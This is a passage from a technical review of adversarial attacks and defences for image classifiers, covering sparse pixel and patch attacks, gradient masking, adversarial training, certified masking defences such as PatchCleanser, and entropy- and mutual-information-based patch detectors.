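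The PSNR between a clean image and a fixed attacked version cannot serve as a penalty for training a classifier, because it does not depend on the classifier's weights. A designer could instead apply the PSNR formula to the network's features for the two images. This would penalise the logarithm of the squared ℓ2 distance between the features, which is minus infinity when they are identical, so the program would need to add a small constant to the squared distance to keep the loss finite.

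PSNR is also a poor training target for a denoiser meant to remove localised attacks before classification, because it can favour a denoiser that leaves the attack in place. If an attacker turns one black pixel white in a 224×224 image, a denoiser that leaves this pixel alone and reproduces everything else perfectly scores 47.0 dB. A denoiser that removes the white pixel but makes an error of 2/255 in every value scores 42.1 dB.

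## Do these defences survive an attacker who adapts to them?

Networks adversarially trained on pixel attacks lose only a little accuracy under a better pixel search, and they keep most of the benefit of the KL term. An attack newer than sAA lowered the robust accuracy of sTRADES at 20 pixels from 61.3% to 58.0%. Patches within the same pixel budget lowered it much further, to 46.7%. The studies of slice ordering, mutual information penalties and gradient penalties include no comparable test. Some of these defences could make a gradient-based attack fail without making the network robust.

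### Why damaging pixels are hard to find

An N-pixel attacker has to choose N positions and a colour for each. The colours are easy to choose with gradient steps, because each can take any value within a fixed range.

The pixel positions are harder to optimise because the set of allowed changes is not convex. A gradient method that keeps only the N largest changes discards most of each step, and what remains may point in a very different direction from the gradient. Zhong and Liu attribute gradient masking in pixel attacks to this effect. In their attack, Sparse-PGD, small changes in the pixel scores have no effect until two pixels swap places in the ranking, so the search easily stalls.

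The details of an attack's search can greatly change the measured robustness. Zhong and Liu attacked one network, trained on ℓ1 attacks, with successive versions of their method. The older attack PGD₀, run without restarts, left the network with 49.4% robust accuracy. Updating positions and colours separately raised robust accuracy to 58.0%, adding the continuous scores cut it to 33.9%, and redrawing the scores at random when the search stalled cut it to 18.1%.

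Training against a weak attack makes the problem worse. A network trained with PGD₀ and the TRADES loss kept 61.1% accuracy under PGD₀, but only 4.5% under the stronger sAA attack.

### Why sparse-AutoAttack combines several searches

sAA runs Sparse-PGD twice, for up to 10,000 steps each time. One run updates the colours only of the pixels it is currently changing, which improves the present set. The other prepares a colour for every pixel, so that a pixel already has a useful colour if it enters the set later. The third member, Sparse-RS, uses no gradient. It starts with random pixels in random extreme colours, swaps some of them for others, and keeps a swap only if the loss moves in the attacker's favour. The number of pixels it swaps at once shrinks as the search proceeds.

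None of the three attacks is the strongest on every network. The table gives robust accuracy from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. Each attack can change up to 20 pixels per image on CIFAR-10 and 50 on ImageNet.

| Network | Sparse-PGD, better run | Sparse-RS | sAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 trained on ℓ2 attacks | 5.8 | 10.9 | 4.7 |
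| CIFAR-10, WideResNet trained on ℓ∞ attacks | 8.7 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| CIFAR-10, sAT | 75.0 | 35.2 | 35.2 |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 |
| ImageNet, XCiT transformer trained on ℓ∞ attacks | 30.5 | 40.3 | 28.4 |

sAT and sTRADES still classify between 75% and 84% of images correctly under the two runs of Sparse-PGD, but 35% and 61% under Sparse-RS. These networks may have learned to defeat the search used in their training. The gap is wider on traffic signs, where Zhong and colleagues let the attacker change 12 pixels. sAT kept at least 96% accuracy there under Sparse-PGD and 43.2% under Sparse-RS.

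Two attacks with similar success rates can also fool a classifier on different images. On the same traffic signs, Zhong and colleagues' one-step method kept 75.2% accuracy under Sparse-RS and 74.4% under each run of Sparse-PGD, but 63.2% under all of them together.

On sTRADES, random search is a stronger attack than following the gradient when the attacker can choose pixels freely, but a much weaker one when the attacker has to use patches. With one 5×5 patch, Sparse-RS (random search) leaves 56.4% accuracy, while Sparse-PGD (gradient-based) leaves 26.7%. With a single image row, the figures are 83.1% and 54.6%.

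### How wrong the gradient can be

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measures an attack's progress by the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit. The attack succeeds when the margin falls below zero.

A gradient-based prediction of a pixel's effect can be wrong by up to λC/2 for a full change of colour (see the discussion of gradient penalties). Here C is the number of colour channels and λ is the fastest rate at which the gradient changes with the pixel's colour. Because the gradient changes as the colour does, the possible error grows with the square of the colour change. When a dense attack changes a pixel by 8/255, the possible error for that pixel is about 1,000 times smaller than for a full change, while the predicted effect is only about 32 times smaller. The possible error is therefore about 32 times smaller relative to the predicted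 effect. An attacker using these predictions can be certain which of two pixels does more damage only if their predicted effects differ by more than the sum of the two possible errors.

Since λ is unknown for a real network, the paper measures the errors directly on 12 CIFAR-10 and five ImageNet networks. A probe search attacked each network and stopped just before step 1,000. On 64 still-unbroken images, the experiment measured the effects of adding every unchanged pixel, in the colour indicated by the gradient, and removing every changed one, then compared these effects with the predictions. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relation, and a negative value means the gradient tends to point the wrong way.

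| Networks | Size of effect, adding a pixel | Ranking of pixels to add | Ranking of pixels to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, nine trained on dense attacks | 0.10 to 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | −0.09 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10, sAT | −0.29 | −0.24 | −0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | −0.13 | −0.17 | −0.14 |
| ImageNet, four trained on dense attacks | −0.05 to 0.04 | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.63 to 0.65 |
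| ImageNet, ordinary | −0.21 | −0.17 | 0.43 |

On the ImageNet networks, the gradient is a poor guide to which new pixels to change, but a fairly good guide to which of the already changed pixels are contributing to the attack. For two of the robust networks, the gradient predicted that adding the top 0.1% of candidate pixels would lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but adding them raised it by 0.02 to 0.05.

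These measurements cover images that had withstood nearly 1,000 steps of the attack, and the gradient may be more useful on images that are easier to attack. On the nine CIFAR-10 networks trained on dense attacks, swaps guided by the gradient succeeded 2.9 to 10.8 times as often as random swaps just before step 100, and 2.1 to 4.6 times as often just before step 1,000. On sAT and sTRADES, they succeeded only 0.6 times as often as random swaps, even just before step 100.

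### An attack that only takes suggestions from the gradient

The paper turns these findings into a new attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS). It starts from N random pixels and repeatedly swaps some of them for others. To choose the swap, it scores the unchanged pixels by predicted damage and the changed ones by how little the attack should lose without them. It then draws pixels at random with probability proportional to

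$$e^{z/T},$$

where z is the number of standard deviations by which a pixel's score exceeds the average. GRS uses T = 4 for additions, so a pixel two standard deviations above average is about 1.6 times as likely to enter as an average one. For removals, where the gradient is often more reliable, it uses T = 1, and the factor is 7.4.

GRS uses the gradient to choose whether to set each colour channel of a new pixel to 0 or 1. It then computes the actual margin and keeps the swap only if the margin has fallen. It does not try the same pixel again until it has accepted another swap, because the gradient, and therefore the ranking, stays the same until then.

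A simple model shows why the acceptance rule matters. Suppose an attack changes 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels, 50 of the 1,024 would help it, and it needs at least ten of those 50 to succeed. Suppose also that the gradient doesn't help locate them. An attack that moves to a new set of 20 pixels at every step, whatever the result, succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps. An attack that swaps one pixel at a time and keeps only improvements never loses a helpful pixel. On average, it finds the first in about 20 steps, the tenth about 45 steps after the ninth, and all ten in about 300 steps.

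In experiments on sTRADES, GRS was a weaker attack when it accepted every swap, as Sparse-PGD does, leaving robust accuracy at 87.2% instead of 58.0%. When GRS could try the same pixels repeatedly, robust accuracy was 62.0%.

The main comparison covers 18 settings, 13 on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet. In 17 of them, GRS matched or beat the strongest single member of sAA and was stronger than the whole ensemble or within one point of it. GRS was significantly stronger than the ensemble in eight settings and significantly weaker in one, the ResNet-18 trained on ℓ2 attacks, where robust accuracy was 6.4% under GRS and 4.7% under the ensemble. In timing tests on CIFAR-10, GRS took 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 images, while all three members of sAA together took 527 to 699 seconds.

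### What remains of the KL term's benefit

The next table compares sAT and sTRADES at 20 pixels. The difference between them is an estimate of the benefit of the TRADES loss with its KL term. The longer run used an earlier version of GRS and about as much computation as sAA.

| Attack | sAT | sTRADES | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-PGD, better run | 75.0 | 80.5 | 5.5 |
| sAA | 35.2 | 61.3 | 26.1 |
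| GRS, 10,000 steps | 34.8 | 58.0 | 23.2 |
| GRS, 23,000 steps | 32.1 | 55.3 | 23.2 |
| sAA and GRS combined | 31.9 | 56.3 | 24.4 |

The stronger attacks reduce the apparent benefit by two to three points, leaving most of it intact. Neither network's score had stabilised, because a longer search kept finding new failures.

On sTRADES, the gradient's predictions for single pixels are misleading, yet GRS beats Sparse-RS by 3.4 points and becomes weaker without its gradient-based choices. The paper leaves open why the gradient still helps.

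Even GRS misses many compact patterns, since it leaves accuracy at 58.0%, 11 points higher than two 3×3 patches do. A search that accepts only immediate improvements may struggle to assemble a patch if the pixels do little damage until most of them are in place. Zhong and Liu's patch results for CIFAR-10 include sTRADES but not sAT, so it is still uncertain how much the KL term helps against the strongest known attack.

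### Where adversarial training leaves the weak pixels

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing vulnerable regions through diverse adversarial examples*, mapped the pixels in an image that can each change a prediction on their own. Robust accuracy does not show where these weak points are. The search resembles the evolutionary one of Su and colleagues, but it lowers a candidate's score when other candidates are close by, so the candidates spread across the image instead of gathering at one spot.

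They compared an ordinary ResNet-18 with two versions trained on dense attacks of about 8/255, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

| Training | Images with a damaging pixel | Damaging pixels found per such image | Share of these in the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.4% | 37.3 | 29.2% |
| Adversarial training | 14.0% | 29.0 | 49.2% |
| TRADES | 9.7% | 17.8 | 53.6% |

Dense adversarial training therefore helps against one-pixel attacks. If we multiply the columns together, ordinary adversarial training appears to have removed about 73% of the damaging pixels on the object itself and 35% of those in the background. For TRADES, the reductions were about 89% and 70%. The background's share of damaging pixels rises because training removes them more slowly there. The number of damaging pixels did increase for a few pairs of classes. Zhao and colleagues suggest training with larger perturbations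 in the background.

The damaging pixels that remain also have less effect. On average, a damaging pixel on the object lowered confidence in the correct class by 74 percentage points in the ordinary network and by 5 points in the TRADES network. A 5-point drop can change the prediction only if the network was already close to choosing another class.

Damaging pixels are mostly specific to one network. Zhao and colleagues compared three ordinarily trained networks and found that any two shared only 5.4% to 7.9% of their damaging pixels, and all three shared just 1.2%. Pixels that fool one network are therefore a poor test of another, even if the second has no defence.

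### Defences that a gradient attack cannot test

Sorting slices adds a step with no useful gradient. With entropy as the measure, a pixel affects its slice's score only when its brightness crosses from one histogram bin to the next, and the score affects the network only when two slices swap order, so the derivative is zero everywhere else. PSNR scores vary smoothly with brightness, but the order still changes in jumps.

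An attack that differentiates the defended network will therefore usually treat the order of the slices as fixed. It can find pixels that do damage in the current order, but it gets no information about which changes would rearrange the slices. Swapping two of the four slices in a CIFAR-10 image moves half the picture, so the attack may miss the most damaging changes.

An attacker who knows about the sorting has several ways around it. The simplest is random search that runs the whole defence, including the sort, on every trial. GRS should also work, because it accepts changes according to their actual effect.

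The attacker could also choose the order. Four slices have only 24 orders. For each one, the attacker can look for the fewest pixel changes that produce it, then use the rest of the budget for a gradient attack that preserves it. With 16 slices there are about 2 × 10¹³ orders, so the attacker would have to concentrate on slices with nearly equal scores. A third option is to replace the sort with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, but keep the real sort for prediction.

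The published one-pixel results for slice ordering have a different weakness. If Ghebrechristos and Alaghband used the evolutionary search of Su and colleagues, the attack did not fail for lack of a gradient, because that search does not use gradients. But their papers do not rule out that the search reused pixels found on an undefended network. Most of those pixels would probably have failed whether or not slice ordering helped, because the weak points of different networks overlap so little.

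Gradient penalties make the gradient small by design, but they do not necessarily reduce λ, the rate at which the gradient changes. If the gradient shrinks and λ does not, the gradient becomes a less reliable guide to the effect of a full change of colour. A gradient attack may then fail because the network is robust or because the attack targets the wrong pixels.

Clipping feature norms could also hide information from an attacker. Once the layer has shortened a feature vector, lengthening the original vector further affects the output only by raising the average length, so the gradient provides little information about how to make a patch's features larger. Yu and colleagues' test was adaptive, but it did not search for the most damaging patch position in each image.

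Few of the penalties have a published sAA result on CIFAR-10. Zhong and colleagues tested several losses while looking for fast ways to train against 20-pixel attacks. Label smoothing, the closest of them to an entropy penalty, had 0.0% accuracy under sAA. MART had 48.0%, NuAT, which penalises the nuclear norm of the difference between clean and attacked outputs, had 51.9%, and AdvLC, which penalises differences in the logits, had 59.6%. Perturbing the weights during training raised the accuracy of their own method from 63.0% to 65.2%. All of these methods train on attacked images, so the scores don't isolate the effect of a penalty.

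The comparison includes no mutual information penalty. Zhou et al. and Xu tested their mutual information penalties only on dense attacks, and Xu's adaptive attack more than halved the apparent robustness of the bottleneck method when it was used without adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz et al. also tested their gradient penalty only on dense attacks.

### What a fair test would include

In a one-pixel attack on a small image, the attacker can try nearly every possible change. A 32×32 image has 1,024 positions, and each pixel has eight extreme colours, so 8,192 predictions cover every combination of the two. Zhao and colleagues ran a similar position-by-position search with 40,960 predictions per image, which took 8.4 seconds on one graphics card. At that speed, testing the extreme colours would take less than two seconds per image, or about half an hour for 1,000 images. The search would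 take longer on a defended network with larger kernels.

Results at this budget are fairly reliable, since three different attacks succeeded at similar rates on the ordinary ResNet-18. Zhao and colleagues' position-by-position search succeeded on 28.5% of images, their spreading search on 28.4%, and ten runs of the original one-pixel attack on 27.2%.

Tests with larger pixel budgets should use both gradient-based and gradient-free searches, with several random starts. Each search should start afresh on the network being tested and run the complete defence on every trial. Pixels found on a different network can only supplement these attacks. In Zhong and Liu's tests with 20 pixels, changes designed for a VGG network fooled a ResNet-18 on at most 43.9% of images, although direct attacks fooled an ordinary ResNet-18 on every image.

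Accuracy at a single pixel budget can be misleading, so the next table gives CIFAR-10 results from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* for three networks at several budgets each.

| Network and attack | 5 pixels | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ℓ∞ attacks, sAA | 44.3 | 23.6 | 10.8 | 6.3 | 0.7 |
| Trained on ℓ2 attacks, sAA | 59.7 | 31.3 | 13.2 | 4.7 | 0.0 |
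| sAT, sAA | 72.9 | 59.2 | 47.2 | 35.2 | 19.5 |
| sAT, Sparse-PGD only | 80.1 | 78.1 | 77.2 | 75.0 | 72.0 |

Training on dense attacks looks almost useless at 20 pixels, but at five pixels it gives substantial protection compared with an ordinary network, which keeps only 5.7%. The ranking of the two dense methods also reverses between 15 and 20 pixels.

The last row shows a warning sign of gradient masking. Giving Sparse-PGD six times as many pixels lowers sAT's accuracy by only eight points, while sAA lowers it by 53. An attack that barely improves with a much larger budget is most likely searching badly.

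Patch attacks need a separate test that covers every position. A 5×5 patch fits into a 32×32 image in 784 positions, and the attacker should be able to choose the most damaging one for each image. Tests of slice ordering should include patches that overlap two or four slices, and should let the attacker target the reference slice when the measure uses one.

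## When is detecting, masking or certifying better than changing the training objective?

Masking is better when the attacker can use only one patch and the defender knows how large it can be. It lowers an ImageNet classifier's clean accuracy by about one percentage point, and its robustness proof covers every position and pattern of the patch. Masking fails against pixels scattered across the image, where adversarial training with a KL penalty works better. Detectors that locate patches by entropy or mutual information work without retraining the classifier or knowing the patch size, but they offer no guarantee, and some take several seconds per image.

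### How two rounds of masking give a guarantee

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) describes a defence that works with any classifier. It covers a square of the image with a mask, classifies what remains, and repeats this with the mask in other positions. The positions overlap enough that at least one mask hides the whole patch, wherever the attacker puts it.

For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k mask positions in each direction, the spacing s and the mask width m are

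$$s=\left\lceil\frac{n-p+1}{k}\right\rceil,\qquad m=p+s-1 .$$

A square patch covering 2% of a 224×224 image is 32 pixels wide. Placing masks at six positions in each direction, 33 pixels apart, gives 36 masks. Each is 64 pixels wide and hides 8% of the image.

The program first classifies the image under each mask. If all 36 labels are the same, it returns that label. Otherwise, for each mask whose label differs from the majority, it keeps that mask in place and adds every mask in turn as a second one. If all the resulting labels match the first mask's label, the program returns that label. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

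Suppose the classifier correctly labels a clean picture of a ship under every pair of masks, and an attacker then adds a patch to make it answer "truck". Some mask hides the whole patch, and under that mask the classifier still answers "ship", so the first-round answers cannot all be "truck". If "truck" is a minority answer, it must come from a mask that leaves part of the patch visible. One of the second masks hides the patch and changes the answer to "ship", so "truck" fails the test. If "truck" is the majority answer, the mask that hides the patch gives the minority answer "ship", which stays the same under every second mask. The program therefore returns "ship" in every case.

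To certify a labelled test image, the defender checks all 666 pairs of masks, including each mask paired with itself. The share of images that pass is the certified accuracy. Unlike accuracy measured under a particular attack, it is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within the size limit. The table gives Xiang and colleagues' results for a vision transformer.

| Data and patch size | Clean, undefended | Clean, defended | Certified | Best earlier certified result |
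|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1% | 84.8 | 84.1 | 66.4 | 32.3 |
| ImageNet, 2% | 84.8 | 83.9 | 62.1 | 26.0 |
| ImageNet, 3% | 84.8 | 83.8 | 59.0 | 19.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.4% | 99.0 | 99.0 | 94.3 | 72.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 2.4% | 99.0 | 98.7 | 89.1 | 60.0 |

A 5×5 patch also covers 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image. After training on such patches, Zhong and Liu's network kept 55.9% accuracy under them, well below the transformer's certified 89.1%. The transformer had the advantage of ImageNet pretraining, but a ResNet that was also pretrained reached 78.8% with the same defence.

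Image resizing complicates this comparison. Xiang and colleagues enlarge CIFAR-10 images to 224×224 before masking, and their certificate applies to patches on the enlarged image. If the attacker changes the original image instead, enlarging it blurs the edges of a 5×5 patch into its surroundings, and the affected area grows to about 55×55 pixels, larger than the 35×35 that the certificate allows. To defend against this attack, a defender would have to mask the original image.

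A single changed pixel affects at most 28×28 pixels after the image is enlarged, which is within the limit, so the 89.1% also holds against every one-pixel attack on CIFAR-10.

### Where the guarantee ends

The main drawback is delay. The transformer took 672 milliseconds per ImageNet image with 36 masks. Using fewer, larger masks cut this to 79 milliseconds but lowered certified accuracy against a 2% patch to 44.3%.

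The defender must also set a maximum patch size in advance, and the proof does not apply to larger patches. Overestimating the size is safer, since it lowers certified accuracy gradually and barely affects clean accuracy. On ImageNet, certified accuracy falls to 46.1% for a 64×64 patch and 20.5% for a 112×112 patch, which covers a quarter of the image.

Certified accuracy also depends on the shape and number of patches. On 500 ImageNet images, it was 68.2% against a square covering 1% of the image and 49.8% against any rectangle up to that area. It was 63.2% against one square covering 2% of the image and 45.8% against two squares covering 1% each.

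This kind of masking is impractical against scattered pixels. For K separate patches, the program must try every combination of K masks, and certification must check every combination of 2K. Twenty separate pixels would require certificates for up to 40 masks at once, but 36 masks blank out the whole image. Masks one pixel wide would leave something to classify, but a 32×32 image would then need about 5 × 10⁴¹ combinations in the first round alone. sTRADES, the adversarial training with a KL penalty described earlier, does give substantial protection against an N-pixel attacker with a budget of 20.

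### Certified results from 2025 and 2026

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) replaces PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking with one. It arranges the masks so that each possible patch lies completely under k of them, and reports certified accuracy up to 13.4 points higher than PatchCleanser's. The number of predictions grows linearly with the number of masks rather than quadratically.

Their decision rule raises a doubt about the guarantee. When the answers disagree and one class appears exactly k times, the program returns that class. Suppose there are 36 masks and k is 4. The four masks that hide the patch give "ship". If the patch changes the answer to "truck" for four of the other masks and the remaining 28 still give "ship", the program returns "truck". Covering the patch four times doesn't prevent this, so the proof needs a further condition to rule it out. PatchCleanser's second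 round deals with the same problem directly.

PatchCleanser's certificate requires the true label, so it can be computed on a labelled test set but not for an individual picture in use. *MRCert* (2026) is the first masking defence to certify recovery after deployment, on images that may already contain a patch. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob and Xiang, 2025) extends the guarantee to pictures with several correct labels by treating each label as a separate yes-or-no question.

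*Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) offers a weaker guarantee, that the true class stays among the classifier's k most probable answers. Its method still certifies between 29.9% and 57.3% of samples at a patch size of 96 pixels. This guarantee would suit a system that shows a person a shortlist, but not one that acts on the top answer.

### Finding a patch by its entropy

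Detectors try to locate the patch and remove it before the picture reaches the network. Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, found that adversarial patches have at least about 30% higher average entropy than pieces of ordinary photographs. Their program slides a window across the image and marks windows whose entropy exceeds

$$\mu+(w_1+w_2)\,\sigma,$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for clean images, w₁ sets how cautious the defence is, and w₂ adjusts to the current picture. A small neural network turns the marked fragments into a complete outline, and the program fills the outline with colours from its surroundings. On ImageNet, this raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under a universal patch from 39.3% to 64.3%, compared with 74.1% on clean images.

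This test is less reliable on complex backgrounds because leaves, crowds and brickwork also contain many brightness levels. The program erases parts of the real scene if the threshold is too low and misses the patch if it is too high. In person detection tests, Jedi raised average precision from 39.6 to 88.2 on indoor pictures, close to the clean score of 91.5. On outdoor pictures, it raised average precision only from 12.2 to 28.0, against a clean score of 53.2.

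An attacker who knows about the defence can try to design a low-entropy patch. When Tarchoun and colleagues did this, the patch partly escaped detection, but its success rate fell from 64% to 8%. They suggest that effective patches may inherently need high entropy, but their search does not settle this. They paused the patch's training at intervals, merged similar colours until the entropy was below the limit, and then resumed. A limit of 5 bits, one of those they tried, still allows 32 equally common brightness levels in any arrangement. An attacker who optimised the arrangement within a fixed palette from the start might do better.

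### Finding a patch by mutual information

Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, compare each window with its neighbours instead. They argue that adjacent pieces of a complicated background still resemble each other, while the surroundings of a patch give no information about its content, so mutual information should be low there. PAD also recompresses the picture at several JPEG quality levels and looks for regions that change by an unusual amount, because a patch often has a different compression history from the photograph. A general-purpose segmentation network then outlines the patch exactly, and PAD paints it black.

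PAD protects object detectors, which find and label things in a scene. Against one natural-looking patch, it raised the mean average precision of the detector Faster R-CNN from 62.8 to 85.0, while Jedi raised it to 64.3. Much of PAD's protection came from the recompression clue. On another detector, using only that clue worked better than using only mutual information against four of five patches.

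*Adversarial Patch EXterminator* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) presents APEX, which reduces interference from the background by searching only areas where the object detector finds an object with at least low confidence. It blurs these areas, computes mutual information between neighbouring windows, gives more weight to regions with high entropy, and combines the result with a map of abrupt edges. It located 82.4% of the instances of a common test patch, compared with 68.9% for PAD and 48.2% for Jedi. Three attacks designed to evade APEX lowered its precision only slightly. Abstract paintings, whose irregular strokes resemble patches, caused false alarms in 27.5% of cases.

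*PatchBlock* reports the opposite pattern, that patches have abnormally high mutual information. It divides the image into windows 50 pixels wide, uses an outlier detector to pick the most unusual 1%, and simplifies those windows while keeping 85% to 90% of their variation. This raised a vision transformer's ImageNet accuracy under attack from 0.0% to 77.9%. None of the attacks in these tests took the defence into account.

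The disagreement about high and low values may come from the way these programs estimate mutual information. Jing and colleagues and Wang and colleagues expect low values in a patch, but their published formulas mark the regions with the highest scores, unless the code inverts the scores. Unrelated noise can easily score high. Two 8×8 windows filled with independent random values on 256 brightness levels have a true mutual information of zero, but the 64 pairs of values almost never repeat, so each value in one window seems to predict its partner in the other. The histogram estimate averages about 5.5 bits out of a possible 6, while two windows of plain sky score 0. In windows this small, the estimate mostly tracks entropy, so a busy background can also inflate it.

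The delay per image varies widely between defences. In Wang and colleagues' tests on one graphics card, Jedi took 2.0 to 3.4 seconds per image, PAD took 4.2 to 6.1, and the full version of APEX took 6.9 to 9.2. PatchBlock, tested on smaller images, took 0.07 seconds on a laptop processor and 0.32 seconds on a small embedded device.

Tarchoun and colleagues also compared Jedi with PatchCleanser. Under the same universal patch on ImageNet, Jedi kept 64.4% accuracy and PatchCleanser 64.0%. PatchCleanser took about ten times as long, so its guarantee mainly added running time rather than reducing accuracy. With only four masks, PatchCleanser took about as long as Jedi, but its accuracy fell to 57.0%, with 4.9% certified.

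### Repairing a single pixel

None of these detectors suits a one-pixel attack. In a 50×50 window, changing one pixel shifts the entropy by at most 0.005 bits, far less than the natural variation between windows.

Repair methods look for isolated pixels that don't fit their surroundings and replace them with plausible values. Morshed and colleagues' review gives three examples. A denoising network that repairs only selected areas stopped 98.6% of one-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10, a mathematical recovery method restored 98.7% accuracy, and a three-stage reconstruction reached 92%. The studies used different networks and procedures, so these figures aren't directly comparable. The recovery method needs manual tuning, and the denoising network can alter legitimate details.

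As with the median filter, the results also depend on whether the attacker searched for an attack with the repair step in place, whereas PatchCleanser's certificate holds regardless of how the attacker searches.

### Which approach suits which situation?

| | Adversarial training | Two-round masking | Patch detection | Pixel repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the classifier | required | optional, but often helpful | none | none |
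| Knowledge of the attack | works best on the shape used in training | maximum patch size and number | none for PAD and APEX; clean-image statistics for Jedi | assumes isolated pixels |
| Extra work per image | none | usually 36 predictions, up to 666 | 0.07 to 9 seconds | one repair step |
| Clean accuracy | 4 points lower for sTRADES on CIFAR-10 | about 1 point lower on ImageNet | almost unchanged for PAD | depends on how many clean pixels change |
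| Guarantee | none | yes, within the size limit | none | none |

Adversarial training suits systems that must respond immediately or that face attacks on scattered pixels. Training on patches, as in the early example *Vax-a-Net* (2020), needs no information penalty. Jing and colleagues object that this approach cannot protect a model already in use and requires more training whenever a new kind of attack appears. Zhong and Liu's patch results support the second objection, since training on the right shape made a large difference.

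A detector is practical when the owner cannot retrain the model and has no reliable limit on patch size, as when protecting an existing camera system. PatchBlock is fast enough for some live uses, while APEX suits stored pictures better. Masking suits decisions that can wait a fraction of a second and where a wrong answer has serious consequences, such as checking a document or a medical image. Masking is also the strongest option against one-pixel attacks on small images, because a single pixel is a very small patch.

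### Training a classifier for the masks

Masking and training work well together. The certification proof holds for any classifier, including one trained with a penalty, but the certified accuracy depends on how well the classifier recognises partly hidden clean images. Resistance to attacks does not by itself raise certified accuracy, and a penalty that lowers clean accuracy may reduce the number of certified images.

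Training can matter a lot when certifying traffic signs. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied PatchCleanser to German road signs with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. A mask over the centre can hide the digits of a speed limit, making 30, 50 and 80 look alike. With one ordinarily trained network, a mask at the border caused errors on about 3% of images, but each of the four central masks caused errors on 50% to 59%. None of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test received a certificate.

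They then trained the classifier on images covered by random pairs of PatchCleanser's masks, choosing central masks more often. They did not change the defence. The table gives their results for ResNet-50.

| Training | Clean, no masking | Clean, with masking | Certified | Under patch attack, with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.2 | 96.1 | 4.8 | 74.6 |
| On masked images | 97.9 | 93.7 | 60.0 | 85.7 |

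The new training raises certified accuracy by 55 points and lowers clean accuracy with masking by 2.4 points. With ordinary training, masking gave slightly lower accuracy under the patch attack than the unprotected network's 76.6%. Saxena and colleagues designed their patches against the unprotected network and placed them at random, so an adaptive attacker could probably reduce the 85.7% accuracy under attack, but not below the certified 60.0%. They trained each network once and tested on 2,000 images.

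Their loss is ordinary cross-entropy, but a KL penalty could serve the same purpose. In the TRADES loss, the masks could take the place of the attacker's changes:

$$L(\theta,x)+\beta\,\max_{i,j}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_\theta(x)\,\|\,P_\theta(x\odot m_i\odot m_j)\big).$$

This would penalise the pair of masks that changes the prediction most. There are only 666 candidate pairs, far fewer than in a search over scattered pixels, so the program could try them all to find the true maximum, or test a random selection to save time. Saxena and colleagues did not test such a penalty, so it is not known whether it would certify more signs than plain training on masked images.
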